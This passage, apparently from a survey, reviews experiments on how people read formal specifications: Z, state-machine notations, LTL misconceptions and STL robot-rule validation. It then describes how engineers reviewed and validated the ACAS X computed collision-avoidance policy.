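In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students who had studied Z for about two months. The students answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols correctly and 79% of those about implications. Their lowest score was 63%, on questions about incomplete operations, which leave some results or situations undefined.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a bank account has a balance and an overdraft limit, and that the only condition on a deposit is:

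balance′ = balance + amount?

In Z, the new overdraft limit could be anything unless the author adds limit′ = limit, much as the AWS engineers had to list unchanged variables in TLA+. In a program, the limit would stay the same because no instruction changes it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that their students read the specifications as if they were programs. A reader can know every symbol in the deposit condition and still make this mistake by not noticing that limit′ = limit is missing.

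Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their results cast doubt on those of Vinter's team, because most of their students understood implications. But the students scored 79%, the same as Vinter's abstract group, and had an easier task. They worked out results from given inputs, while Vinter's participants often had to reason backwards. The students also did worse when one implication contained another, getting 66% correct compared with 83% for a single implication.

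They also asked students which of several equivalent specifications they preferred. In one comparison, most students chose the version without the symbol for a finite set, but most of them were unsure what this symbol meant. Their choice may therefore have had little to do with which version was better designed.

### State machines and the features people prefer

Leveson's group had designed the AND/OR tables in the TCAS II specification and blamed internal events for many of the specification's errors. *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* (Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, 2002) reports an experiment on these and other features of state-machine notations. Twelve graduate students, six in computer science and six in aerospace engineering, spent between 2.75 and 4 hours reading equivalent specifications of small aerospace systems. They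 also ranked the specifications.

The researchers compared four ways of writing the rules for when an aircraft's flight management system should change its speed mode: English text, logical formulas, AND/OR tables and diagrams of logic gates. Nine of the 12 students ranked the tables as most readable, and seven ranked the formulas last.

The students generally answered questions well in all four notations. The main exception was adding a new mode to the formulas, which four students got wrong, mostly because of mismatched brackets. The equivalent question for tables only involved adding one condition to an existing mode, so the comparison was not quite fair to the formulas. The experiment provides good evidence that people like AND/OR tables, but little evidence that they understand them better than the other notations.

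For other features, preferences and performance were further apart:

| Feature | What students preferred | How they performed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events | Seven of 12 found the version with events more readable | 11 could not edit it correctly |
| Hierarchies, which group several states into a larger one | All 12 found the version with a hierarchy easier to read | Half made errors with it that they did not make with the flat version |

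The students who misread the hierarchical version did not realise they had. The researchers illustrate hierarchies with a traffic light whose large "On" state contains a smaller state for each colour. A single arrow from "On" to "Off" means that the light can switch off from any colour. This keeps the diagram simple, but someone who looks only at the arrows attached to "Red" could miss that the light can switch off from red.

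The students also disagreed about macros, the named pieces of logic that kept the TCAS II tables small. Only five found the version with macros more readable, but 11 found it easier to edit. Students complained about turning pages to look up each name.

The computer scientists finished in about three hours and the aerospace students in almost four, with similar accuracy. Zimmerman and colleagues had expected the aerospace students to benefit from knowing about aircraft, but familiarity with state machines seems to have mattered more for speed than familiarity with the application. However, the questions required students to interpret the specifications, not judge whether the rules made sense for an aircraft, so aerospace knowledge had little chance to help.

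The study had only 12 participants, and the researchers called it preliminary. They had also helped design some of the notations. They used real systems but kept them small, so the study does not show how the features would affect someone reading hundreds of pages.

### Common misunderstandings of LTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has few operators, and each has a simple definition. Yet when a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL at a research talk, neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two researchers who were there wondered how common such mistakes were, which led to the four-round study in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). The study collected likely misconceptions from 90 students, then tested for them in 57 students, 29 researchers and another 11 students. Most of the 29 researchers worked in formal methods or artificial intelligence, and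 all had met LTL before.

Participants translated in both directions between LTL and English. The table shows how often they were wrong:

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

They also judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The operator U, for "until", caused the most trouble. For a panel of coloured lights, Red U Blue means that Blue eventually comes on and that Red stays on until then. Two traces expose the commonest misreadings:

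| Trace | Common misreading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red stays on for ever, and Blue never comes on | Satisfied | Violated |
| Red is on, then Blue comes on while Red stays on | Violated | Satisfied |

Both misreadings fit the way people use "until" in English. Someone who promises to wait until a friend arrives has not promised that the friend will come, and we usually expect the waiting to stop when the friend arrives. About half of the 57 students, most of the 11 and a few researchers thought that Blue did not have to come on at all.

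A different mistake appeared when people had to write "Red is on in exactly one state". Several wrote:

F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red)

This formula means that at some point Red is on and is never on again. It looks right if you imagine the first time Red comes on. But F can refer to any state, as this trace shows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | On | Off | On | Off |

The trace satisfies the formula because step 3 is followed only by states in which Red is off. Red has nevertheless been on twice. If "Red" meant that a medical pump was delivering a dose, the formula would allow any number of doses as long as there was a last one. A correct version is:

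¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red)

Here Red must be off until the one state in which it is on, so an earlier dose would violate the formula. Four answers from researchers showed this misunderstanding of F, and 15 students made the same mistake. Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. Someone who writes the wrong formula in good faith would probably also approve it when reviewing a colleague's work.

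People also read an "always" into formulas that lacked one. The formula Red ⇒ X X X Red only means that if Red is on at the start, it must be on three steps later. Some readers thought it applied every time Red came on. When participants wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out a necessary G ("always").

Several participants thought that this longer formula made the red light blink for ever:

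G(Red ⇒ (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red))

Whenever Red is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the step after that. A light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suggest that participants might have avoided this error if the study had asked them to give one trace that satisfied the formula and one that did not.

### Changes to tools and teaching

Some mistakes came from replacing symbols with English words. The 57 students used a language in which the operator X, meaning "at the next step", was written as "after". In English, "after" usually connects two events, so some students put a condition on each side of it. The tool accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues changed the word to "next_state" for the last group, which seemed to help.

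The tool had accepted these formulas because it treated a space between two conditions as "and". After the researchers reported the problem, the people responsible for Alloy, a related language, agreed to allow this only at line breaks. Greenman and colleagues also offer a free online LTL Tutor. They warn that explaining the definitions more clearly may not be enough, because research on teaching suggests people often keep their misconceptions unless they actively work through them.

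The study has some weaknesses. All the students took the same course at one university, and each researcher answered only nine questions. Nobody could test their interpretation with a model checker, which could have helped them correct some errors. But a model checker may find no violation if an engineer makes the same mistake in a design and its specification.

### Formal notation compared with legal English

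A formal specification could be hard to read and still be clearer than the English alternative. *Preliminary Study to Empirically Investigate the Comprehensibility of Requirements Specifications* (Carew, Exton and colleagues, 2005) compared the two using the rules for transferring votes in Irish elections. Four postgraduates read the rules as legal text and four read them as a Java program. The median scores were 6.5 out of 10 for the legal text and 3.5 for Java.

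This pilot study used Java, which is not a specification language, because an earlier experiment by Snook and Harrison had found little difference between understanding Java and Z. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but the Java readers took significantly longer per correct answer. Those readers also had to switch between six documents, while the legal text was much shorter.

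In the main study of *An empirical investigation of the comprehensibility of requirements specifications*, Carew, Exton and Buckley (2005) replaced Java with CafeOBJ, a formal specification language. Participants had received 25 hours of training in formal methods, but they still understood the legal text better than the CafeOBJ.

The result doesn't show that English is always the better choice, because lawyers had drafted the election rules carefully to avoid ambiguity, and few software requirements get the same attention. Even this text often confused one postgraduate in the pilot, who thought aloud while reading it and got only four answers right. Still, the result undermines the idea that exact semantics are enough to make a specification easier to understand.

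### Preference, training and who took part

Across these experiments, people's opinions about readability were unreliable. Finney's students disliked a layout that did not lower their scores, and Zimmerman's students liked hierarchies that caused errors. Engineers who call a notation readable may therefore be describing how comfortable they find it. Comfort can still matter, because people are more likely to review a document they don't mind reading, but it is weak evidence that they will find its mistakes.

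More experienced readers usually did better. In the study by Vinter and colleagues, years of experience with Z correlated with correct answers about "if" (0.41). In the LTL study, researchers also made fewer errors than students. But even people who had used a notation for years made some of the same mistakes as beginners, so training reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Only a minority of these errors were about the meaning of individual symbols. People could know what ⇒ or F meant and still overlook a case that the whole formula allowed. Changes to notation, such as meaningful names or shorter schemas, can help with some of this, but they are less likely to help a reader think of a second dose from the pump or a light that never comes on, because those cases do not appear in the text.

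The participants also had an easier job than real reviewers in some ways. Their specifications were short, and the questions directed them to the cases that mattered. None of the experiments tested whether people would notice a missing requirement. But real reviewers often have more time, and tools and colleagues to help them.

The experiments involved more than 500 people, but the researchers identified only one group as practising professionals, the 22 people in Vinter's study, who worked in software. Some of the students may also have had jobs in industry. No experiment tested pilots or signalling engineers on specifications from their own field. We therefore know much more about how students read unfamiliar specifications than about how domain experts read specifications of systems they know well.

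## Two experiments on judging robot behaviour from signal temporal logic

In the experiments on Z, state machines and LTL, readers mostly had to say what a specification meant or whether one trace satisfied it. Someone who approves a robot's rules has to consider every run that the rules permit. Two experiments from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, tested people on this harder task using signal temporal logic (STL). In both, participants read a specification for a robot in a simple game and decided whether a robot that obeyed it would always win.

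### Papers that called temporal logic interpretable

Before their experiment, Siu and colleagues looked for papers that had tested whether outside readers could interpret temporal logic, and found none. They searched one database, Web of Science, for papers on temporal logic that also used the words "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 papers, and 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their approach, but none built that research into its method.

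The search would have missed papers that used other words, such as "readable". But if tests on outside readers were common, the 25 papers would probably have included at least one.

Siu and colleagues found only one explicit attempt to make learned specifications easier to interpret. It aimed for shorter formulas but did not test them on readers. A formula they quote from related work contains the clause G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31). A reader who knows the notation can tell that the speed in the y direction must stay at 3.31 or more between times 473 and 490. To judge whether that is acceptable, the reader also needs to know where the vehicle could be at those times and what else could be there.

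### A specification that permits a losing run

An invented example shows how someone can understand a formula and still approve it wrongly. A robot starts at (0,0), the bottom left corner of a grid, and has ten steps. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. To win, it must reach x ≥ 5 within the ten steps. It loses if it ever comes within one cell of a guard at (3,1), counting diagonals. The guard never moves. The specification is:

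F[0,10](x ≥ 5) ∧ G[0,10](y ≤ 4)

The robot must get to column 5 or beyond at some point in the ten steps, and must never go above row 4. Here are two of the runs this permits:

| Run | Steps to reach x = 5 | Satisfies the specification? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to (0,4), then right along y = 4 | 9 | Yes | Wins |
| Right along y = 0 | 5 | Yes | Loses at (2,0), diagonally next to the guard |

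A reader who thinks only of the first run will see that it obeys both clauses, avoids the guard and arrives in time, and will approve the specification. They have understood every symbol and judged that run correctly, but they have shown only that a robot following the specification can win. They also needed to check that it must. A robot that prefers short routes would take the second run.

Repairing the specification is also harder than it looks. Here are three clauses that someone might add:

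| Added clause | What happens |
|---|---|
| G[0,10](y ≥ 3) | No run satisfies the specification, because the robot starts at y = 0 |
| F[0,10](y = 4) | The robot can still pass the guard along y = 0 and then climb to (5,4), which takes nine steps |
| G[0,10](x ≤ 1 ∨ x ≥ 5 ∨ y ≥ 3) | Every permitted run wins |

The third clause keeps the robot out of the nine cells with x from 2 to 4 and y from 0 to 2, which are the guard's own cell and its neighbours. The robot can still go round them along y = 3 or y = 4.

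### The first experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, partly from a pool of volunteers from the general public and partly by emailing research groups in formal methods. The game was capture the flag. Blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home, while avoiding any red robots, which did not move. Participants learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60. They chose between three answers:

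- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

In the grid example, the third answer is correct for the original specification, and the second is correct after adding G[0,10](y ≥ 3).

The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News that they amounted to a paragraph of text at most and were much shorter than those of any real system. Participants saw some as raw formulas, some as indented English text with each condition on its own line, and some as decision trees, which machine learning researchers often consider easy to interpret. The researchers paid for each correct answer and gave a bonus for the best score, so participants had a reason to try.

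On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The 45% may slightly understate how well participants could tell good specifications from bad ones, because those who correctly rejected a bad specification but gave the wrong one of the two reasons presumably got no credit.

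Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification significantly affected accuracy. The English text replaced every symbol with words, so unfamiliar symbols cannot explain most of the difficulty. Participants still tended to prefer the text, and several commented that it helped to see what the symbols meant. They tended to make slightly more errors on more complex specifications, and a wider range of lengths might have shown a clearer effect.

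### Approving too readily

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly and usually misjudged those that allowed the robot to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. The bias is dangerous in a safety review, where the most serious errors are approvals of bad specifications.

They suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, like the reader who finds the route along y = 4. They also cite psychological research in which people took longer to process negative than positive information.

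The pattern could arise without a preference for saying yes, because a reader has to find a losing run to reject a specification correctly. Someone who looks for one and fails will probably answer "valid". A warning to be more sceptical might help with a bias, but a reader who cannot find the losing run needs help searching.

Siu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the earlier data on LTL, where participants had judged whether single traces satisfied a formula. Those participants were right significantly more often than wrong, except when the last group of 11 students judged traces that violated the formula. This exception fits an affirmation bias but supports it only weakly, because with so few students even a real difference could fail to reach significance.

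### Confidence and expertise

Familiarity with formal methods did predict accuracy significantly, although the correlation was only 0.28. The researchers lowered some participants' self-ratings after reading their explanations, because a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

Thirteen participants rated their familiarity at least four out of five. They were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A manager could not use either group's confidence to decide which approvals to trust. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a small difference in the familiar group too.

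Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods usually write specifications or build tools that use them, and rarely check by hand everything a specification permits. They suggest that experience in finding ways to break rules, which auditors and quality inspectors have, may be more useful than experience in writing them.

### The second experiment

If readers approve specifications because they don't explore enough runs, making them produce examples might help. Hurley and colleagues, who included Siu, tested this with 55 adults, mostly from the same pool of volunteers. In a simpler game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of any opponent, and the opponents did not move. Each participant judged ten specifications and had only two possible answers, valid and invalid. The specifications were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols, and used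 words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of logical symbols.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups first had to draw runs on the grid that satisfied the specification, either three that won before answering "valid" or one that lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any run that broke the specification, while the other group got no feedback.

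| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who appeared to have given up and four who thought aloud during the task. Overall accuracy was 65%. All three groups did significantly better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant.

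Drawing runs took much longer, and any benefit was too small for this experiment to detect. The experiment rules out a dramatic benefit, but with only about 15 people in each group and individual scores varying by about 15 percentage points, it could easily have missed a useful improvement of ten points.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs participants drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some participants miscounted the time limit by one step, some ignored whole clauses, and some submitted short runs that made no sense. In the group with feedback, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 runs. Many participants therefore had trouble with single runs as well as with the full set.

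Drawing a run that satisfied the specification did not reliably lead people to the right answer. Whether or not the specification was valid, people who answered "valid" had usually drawn runs that satisfied it, and people who answered "invalid" were more likely to have drawn runs that broke it. Some of those who correctly rejected an invalid specification therefore did so for a bad reason, because they objected to a run that the specification already ruled out.

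Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing examples may have focused people on a small part of what was possible. In the grid example, someone could draw three different routes along the upper rows, each safe and within the rules, and then approve the specification, even though the extra examples gave them no better reason to do so.

One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and looked for a way it could get caught within the rules. If there was none, they checked whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. In the grid example, this method leads almost immediately to the route along y = 0.

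The affirmation bias did not reappear in the second experiment, where whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. Having to draw runs may have counteracted the bias in two of the groups. But the second experiment also collected at most 510 answers for its main analysis, compared with 1,860 in the first, so it was less likely to detect a bias of the same size. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect either, though only seven participants rated themselves above three out of five.

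### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

It would be wrong to conclude that people improved by 20 percentage points between the two experiments. The first had three possible answers and the second had two, so guessing was more successful in the second. A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random from n options. Then:

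accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

k is about 0.18 for 45% with three options and 0.30 for 65% with two options, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 12.

Even this comparison is rough, because the affirmation bias shows that people do not guess evenly between the options. The experiments also used different games and specifications, and only the second excluded people who gave up. The second experiment's control group, which did not have to draw, scored 62%, so drawing cannot account for most of the difference.

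Both results are poor, which matters more than the comparison to anyone who has to rely on such reviews. Hurley and colleagues say that 60 to 70% accuracy would be unacceptable for most practical uses of automation.

### Objections to the experiments

Most of the participants were novices, and nobody would ask a novice to certify a robot. Siu and colleagues reply that most people who use robots will have no training in formal methods, and that papers calling specifications interpretable rarely say they mean interpretable to experts. Their more experienced participants also did only slightly better. These points are a fair answer to the broad claim that "people" can interpret temporal logic, but they apply less to reviewers who know the subject well, such as the pilots who read the TCAS II tables. Hurley and colleagues agree that people familiar with the application would be more useful participants,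 but the games were new, so there were no domain experts to recruit.

Participants also had only one session to learn. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that much of the research that found strong benefits from active learning measured them over a semester or more. They recommend experiments with several sessions. The Amazon engineers needed two to three weeks to become productive in TLA+, so an hour or less is very little time for training to help.

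Because the games were artificial, the researchers could define the goal exactly and score how well participants judged specifications against it. Real goals, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, are much harder to define. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people cannot check a specification against a simple goal, they will probably do worse with a complicated one. This is plausible for newcomers, but a signalling engineer may find a complicated rule about familiar equipment easier to judge than a simple rule about an unfamiliar game.

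The choice of variables may matter even more. Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote every specification in terms of grid coordinates. They explain that statements about the distance to the goal and to the opponents would have made the task trivial. With such a variable, the repaired grid specification could be:

F[0,10](x ≥ 5) ∧ G[0,10](distance to guard > 1)

Most readers could approve this at a glance. The experiments therefore show that people struggle with STL when its variables are far from what they care about, not that they struggle with all STL. The TCAS II group reduced the same problem by using concepts that aviation experts already knew. But someone has to know that the distance to the guard matters before they can include it, so by the time they have written that clause, they have already done much of the validation.

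Another objection is that people should not do this task unaided, since a model checker could search every run of these small games and find any that lost. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their task can be seen as verification, because the goal was precise enough for a computer to check. They used that goal to stand in for goals that nobody has managed to write down, where a model checker cannot help. They also accept that predicting every consequence of a policy is a lot to ask of a reader. But this is the task that matters if someone relies on reading a specification to decide that a robot is safe. Siu told MIT News that the results are not a reason to abandon formal specifications, but that researchers need to work on how they present them and how people use them.

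### Research since 2024

No other group seems to have repeated either experiment. Some later studies ask readers what they think of specifications without testing whether they can find mistakes. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated program specifications, some of them written by a language model, from one to five. They rated SpecSyn's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Such ratings are weak evidence that a reader would notice an error, because preference and performance have often diverged in other experiments.

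Readers also struggle with explanations that don't use formal logic. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested other ways of explaining agents that had learned by trial and error. Participants had to work out which of four goals an agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 53% of the time with the best method and 22.5% with the worst. The poor results with STL therefore don't show that another form of explanation would do better.

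Laypeople can do well with temporal logic when the question is narrower. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for exploring the behaviour of a simulated self-driving car. Users choose conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car" and "ends in lane 4", and the tool translates these into a version of LTL and finds matching video clips. After about ten minutes of training, 40 people, who were not required to have a background in logic, matched such queries to videos or English descriptions. They answered six questions with four options each, and on four of those questions about 90% of the answers were correct.

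These participants had familiar terms such as "lane" and "behind", and they only had to recognise what a query described, not decide whether every run that matched it was safe. About 90% of their mistakes came from confusing the positions of cars, or from misunderstanding or ignoring conditions that applied during the clip. The missing clause in the grid example is the same kind of condition, since it concerns what happens between the start and the goal.

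Amitai and colleagues also asked 13 graduate students to find the event that made a car start behaving differently, for example by trying to hit other cars. The eight who used the query tool did better than the five who watched a fixed selection of clips, and they formed and tested their own theories about the car. The groups were very small, but the task is closer to the search for a losing run that participants in the STL experiments found hard.

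In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) never show the user the formula. A language model translates the user's requirement into STL, and software translates the formula back into English for the user to accept or correct. In one example, the user wants a blind to stay closed for five minutes. The first formula uses F instead of G, so the English version says that the blind is closed "at some point". The user notices the error, and the model corrects the formula.

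Human users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, including every session with the best of the seven language models. Experts judged 629 of 634 accepted formulas to be correct, but that audit assessed the system's automated judge, so it does not show how many errors human users would miss. The users also had an easier question to answer than Siu's participants, because they were judging whether the formula matched what they had meant. Someone who had asked for a robot that reaches column 5 and stays below row 5 would accept the faulty grid specification, because it accurately translates an incomplete request.

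Another approach is to ask people about runs and leave the formulas to a computer. The program in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts with many candidate formulas. It finds a run that satisfies one candidate but not another, asks the user whether the run is acceptable, and discards every formula that misclassifies it. On the grid, such a program could compare the original specification with the repaired one and show the user the route along y = 0. The user would only have to notice that the robot runs into the guard.

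In tests on 36 target formulas, the program started with ten examples and needed fewer than seven questions on average when it compared all the remaining candidates. However, the answers came from a simulated user that always labelled the runs correctly. The method also assumes that the right formula is among the candidates. Roy and Huang call temporal logic "interpretable", but they designed their method on the assumption that non-experts cannot judge whether a formula captures what they want.

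Hurley and colleagues had similarly suggested showing reviewers a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the specification, since these may be the runs where the rules don't match the intention. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that helps researchers choose which simulated robot runs to watch, using robustness, STL's measure of the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. This saves time when there are hundreds of runs, but robustness only measures what the formula mentions.

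In the grid example, the original formula has no clause about the guard. The robustness of two clauses joined by "and" is the smaller of their two values. The safe route along y = 4 touches the upper limit, so its robustness is 0. A losing route that goes straight along y = 0 and continues to (10,0) passes right beside the guard but scores 4. A reviewer who watched only the lowest-scoring runs could therefore see the safe route and miss the losing one.

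## ACAS X, the computed policy that succeeded TCAS II's rules

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that includes the successor to TCAS II. It gives airline pilots the same kinds of advice, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, but chooses the advice by looking up numbers in a large computed table. Participants in the STL experiments at least had a short formula to read, but nobody could review the ACAS X table by reading it, so its engineers had to check other things.

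### Why engineers replaced the rules

By 2010 the rules of TCAS II had become very hard to change. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos et al., 2010), which set out the new approach, describes logic that people had adjusted by hand for many years, including rules "whose justification has been lost". One recent correction had caused unexpected problems in other parts of the logic. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

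Pilots and engineers who reviewed the RSML specification in the 1990s could confirm that a table matched what they knew about TCAS II, but they still had no way to predict how changing the table would affect the number of collisions. Michael Castle, an engineer who advised the FAA, said in 2014 that only "a small set of people" really understood the pseudocode (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*). He also said that more than 80% of TCAS II's alerts came when the aircraft were safely and intentionally separated. Engineers wanted fewer of these alerts, but each change to the rules could make the system less safe in some other situation.

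### How a computer calculates the advice

To make ACAS X, engineers specify the possible states and actions, a model of what may happen after each action, and a list of costs. For the airliner version, the state consists of the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, and the previous advisory. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and pilots take varying times to respond. A near collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very high cost. An advisory has a small cost, and reversing one costs extra.

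A method called dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in every state by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass:

cost of state s = min over actions a of ( immediate cost of a + average cost of the next state )

In an invented example, another aircraft will pass in two steps, and the state is the number of levels between the two aircraft. If the gap is zero when they pass, they collide, which costs 1. There are two actions:

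- **Wait** costs nothing. The gap shrinks by one level with a probability of 25%, grows by one with a probability of 25%, and otherwise stays the same. A gap of zero has a 50% chance of growing to one.
- **Advise** costs 0.1 and always adds one level to the gap.

The computer fills in the costs for the last step first, then uses the lower cost in each row to work out the step before:

| Gap | Wait, one step left | Advise, one step left | Wait, two steps left | Advise, two steps left |
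|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

With a gap of one level and two steps left, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.075. Advising has a penalty of 0.1, so the policy is to wait. The aircraft may drift apart by themselves, and if they don't, there is still time for an advisory.

Now suppose that pilots respond in time to only 70% of advisories, and that the gap otherwise stays the same. In the same state, the cost of waiting is 0.15 and the cost of advising is 0.13, so the policy advises immediately. The engineers change an assumption about pilots, and the computer calculates the new behaviour.

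A badly chosen cost can be dangerous. If pilots always respond but an advisory costs 0.3, the policy issues no advisory with one step left and a gap of one level, because waiting costs only 0.25. This leaves a one in four chance of a collision. A reviewer might think 0.3 sounds high, but would have to do the calculation to find this out. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that designers may find it hard to think in relative costs, and suggest instead choosing the cost that produces the desired level of safety.

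The real table stores a score for every action in every state on a grid. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that the scores correspond roughly to outcomes, with large negative values for near collisions and small ones for advisories. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state every second, combines the scores of nearby grid points and picks the best action. It also adjusts some scores, for example to discourage descending near the ground.

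This policy is optimised from a model, not learned from flight data, by imitating pilots or by trial and error. Engineers used radar recordings to build realistic encounters for testing. Nobody wrote the policy's individual decisions, however, and this resemblance to a learned policy matters to a reviewer.

### What people reviewed instead

Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that the new logic "may not be directly comprehensible by an engineer", so the safety community would need to trust the method that produced it. In practice, engineers also checked what the method produced. Holland and colleagues describe producing nine versions of the table over 15 months, simulating each one, listing the behaviour they disliked and changing the costs.

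The first version of ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice to the pilot ten times in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite, which is effectively a hand-written rule. The final version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS II. The original penalties had left out an important requirement, which the engineers noticed by looking at what the policy did.

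The engineers replayed more than 100,000 encounters that had triggered TCAS II in real traffic. They examined hundreds by hand, especially those where ACAS X and TCAS II behaved very differently. When they found something undesirable, they described it in general terms and had a computer search for it in the other encounters. A person therefore had to recognise each problem only once, but could do so only by looking at an encounter that contained it.

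They also used policy plots, which fix the speeds of the aircraft and show the advice for each combination of altitude and time. In one plot by Holland and colleagues, both aircraft fly level. TCAS II issues an alert when they are 500 feet apart vertically, but ACAS X does not. Aircraft often pass safely at that distance, so an aviation expert can see why the change is useful without knowing how the computer calculated the policy.

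Other plots are harder to judge. In those by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the policy gives no advice when a collision is only seconds away. Their model assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond, so an advisory would come too late and only incur a penalty. A reviewer who didn't know this could mistake the lack of advice for a serious error. If some pilots responded immediately, however, advice might be worthwhile right up to the last moment. Each plot also covers only one combination of speeds, and problems may occur at others.

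### Simulations and flight tests

Holland and colleagues estimated from simulations that the 2013 version of ACAS X cut the risk of a near collision to 1.48% of what it would be with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS II. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that a later version reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS II, depending on the set of simulated encounters.

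These figures depend on the simulation as well as the policy. Engineers usually simulate each encounter with perfect altimeters, then add a random error to the final vertical distance. But Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* points out that an altimeter error can also change the advice. For example, if the lower aircraft appears to be the higher one, the system may tell it to climb past the other.

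Stroeve put the altimeter errors into the simulation itself and compared the results with the usual method:

| Type of encounter | Increase in estimated near collisions, TCAS II | Increase, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners. Stroeve suggests, as a possible explanation, that its designers tuned it too closely to the simplified simulations. The percentages compare two estimates for the same system, so they do not show that ACAS Xa is more dangerous than TCAS II. ACAS Xa resolved these encounters considerably better than TCAS II when there were no sensor errors. A reviewer who looked only at the usual results would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

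The ACAS Xa team used flight tests to check its simulations. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, used the results to correct its simulation tools, and found several performance problems. Pilots also commented on the alerts. In a later nine-month evaluation, the team flew ACAS Xa across the United States in ordinary traffic and found that its traffic alerts and tracking needed further changes. Such tests show how the system behaves around real pilots and sensors, but safety and cost limit them to a tiny fraction of the situations in the table.

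### What regulators accepted

The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018 without requiring anyone to read the whole table. During development, the designers regularly presented safety and alert figures to committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers, and outside groups often evaluated the system themselves. The resulting standard sets the required performance and tests, and supplies code for manufacturers to implement. An FAA order sets the requirements for approved equipment.

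Stroeve counts 362 algorithms in 489 pages of the ACAS Xa standard, covering tasks such as tracking other aircraft and looking up scores in tables that RTCA distributes separately. The standard leaves out the probabilistic model and the costs that produced those tables, so a manufacturer can check that its equipment gives the correct advice but cannot learn from the standard why that advice is best. Engineers had already lost the reasons for some TCAS II rules, and the same could happen to ACAS X unless someone preserves the model and costs.

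Katz and colleagues reported that airliners still had to carry TCAS as of October 2025. ACAS Xa was an accepted international standard, and its designers had made it compatible with TCAS because they expected both to remain in use for a long time. Standards bodies published a standard for ACAS Xu, the drone version, in 2020. Katz and colleagues were still calling for a helicopter version, ACAS Xr, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025.

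### Comparing the table with hand-written safe regions

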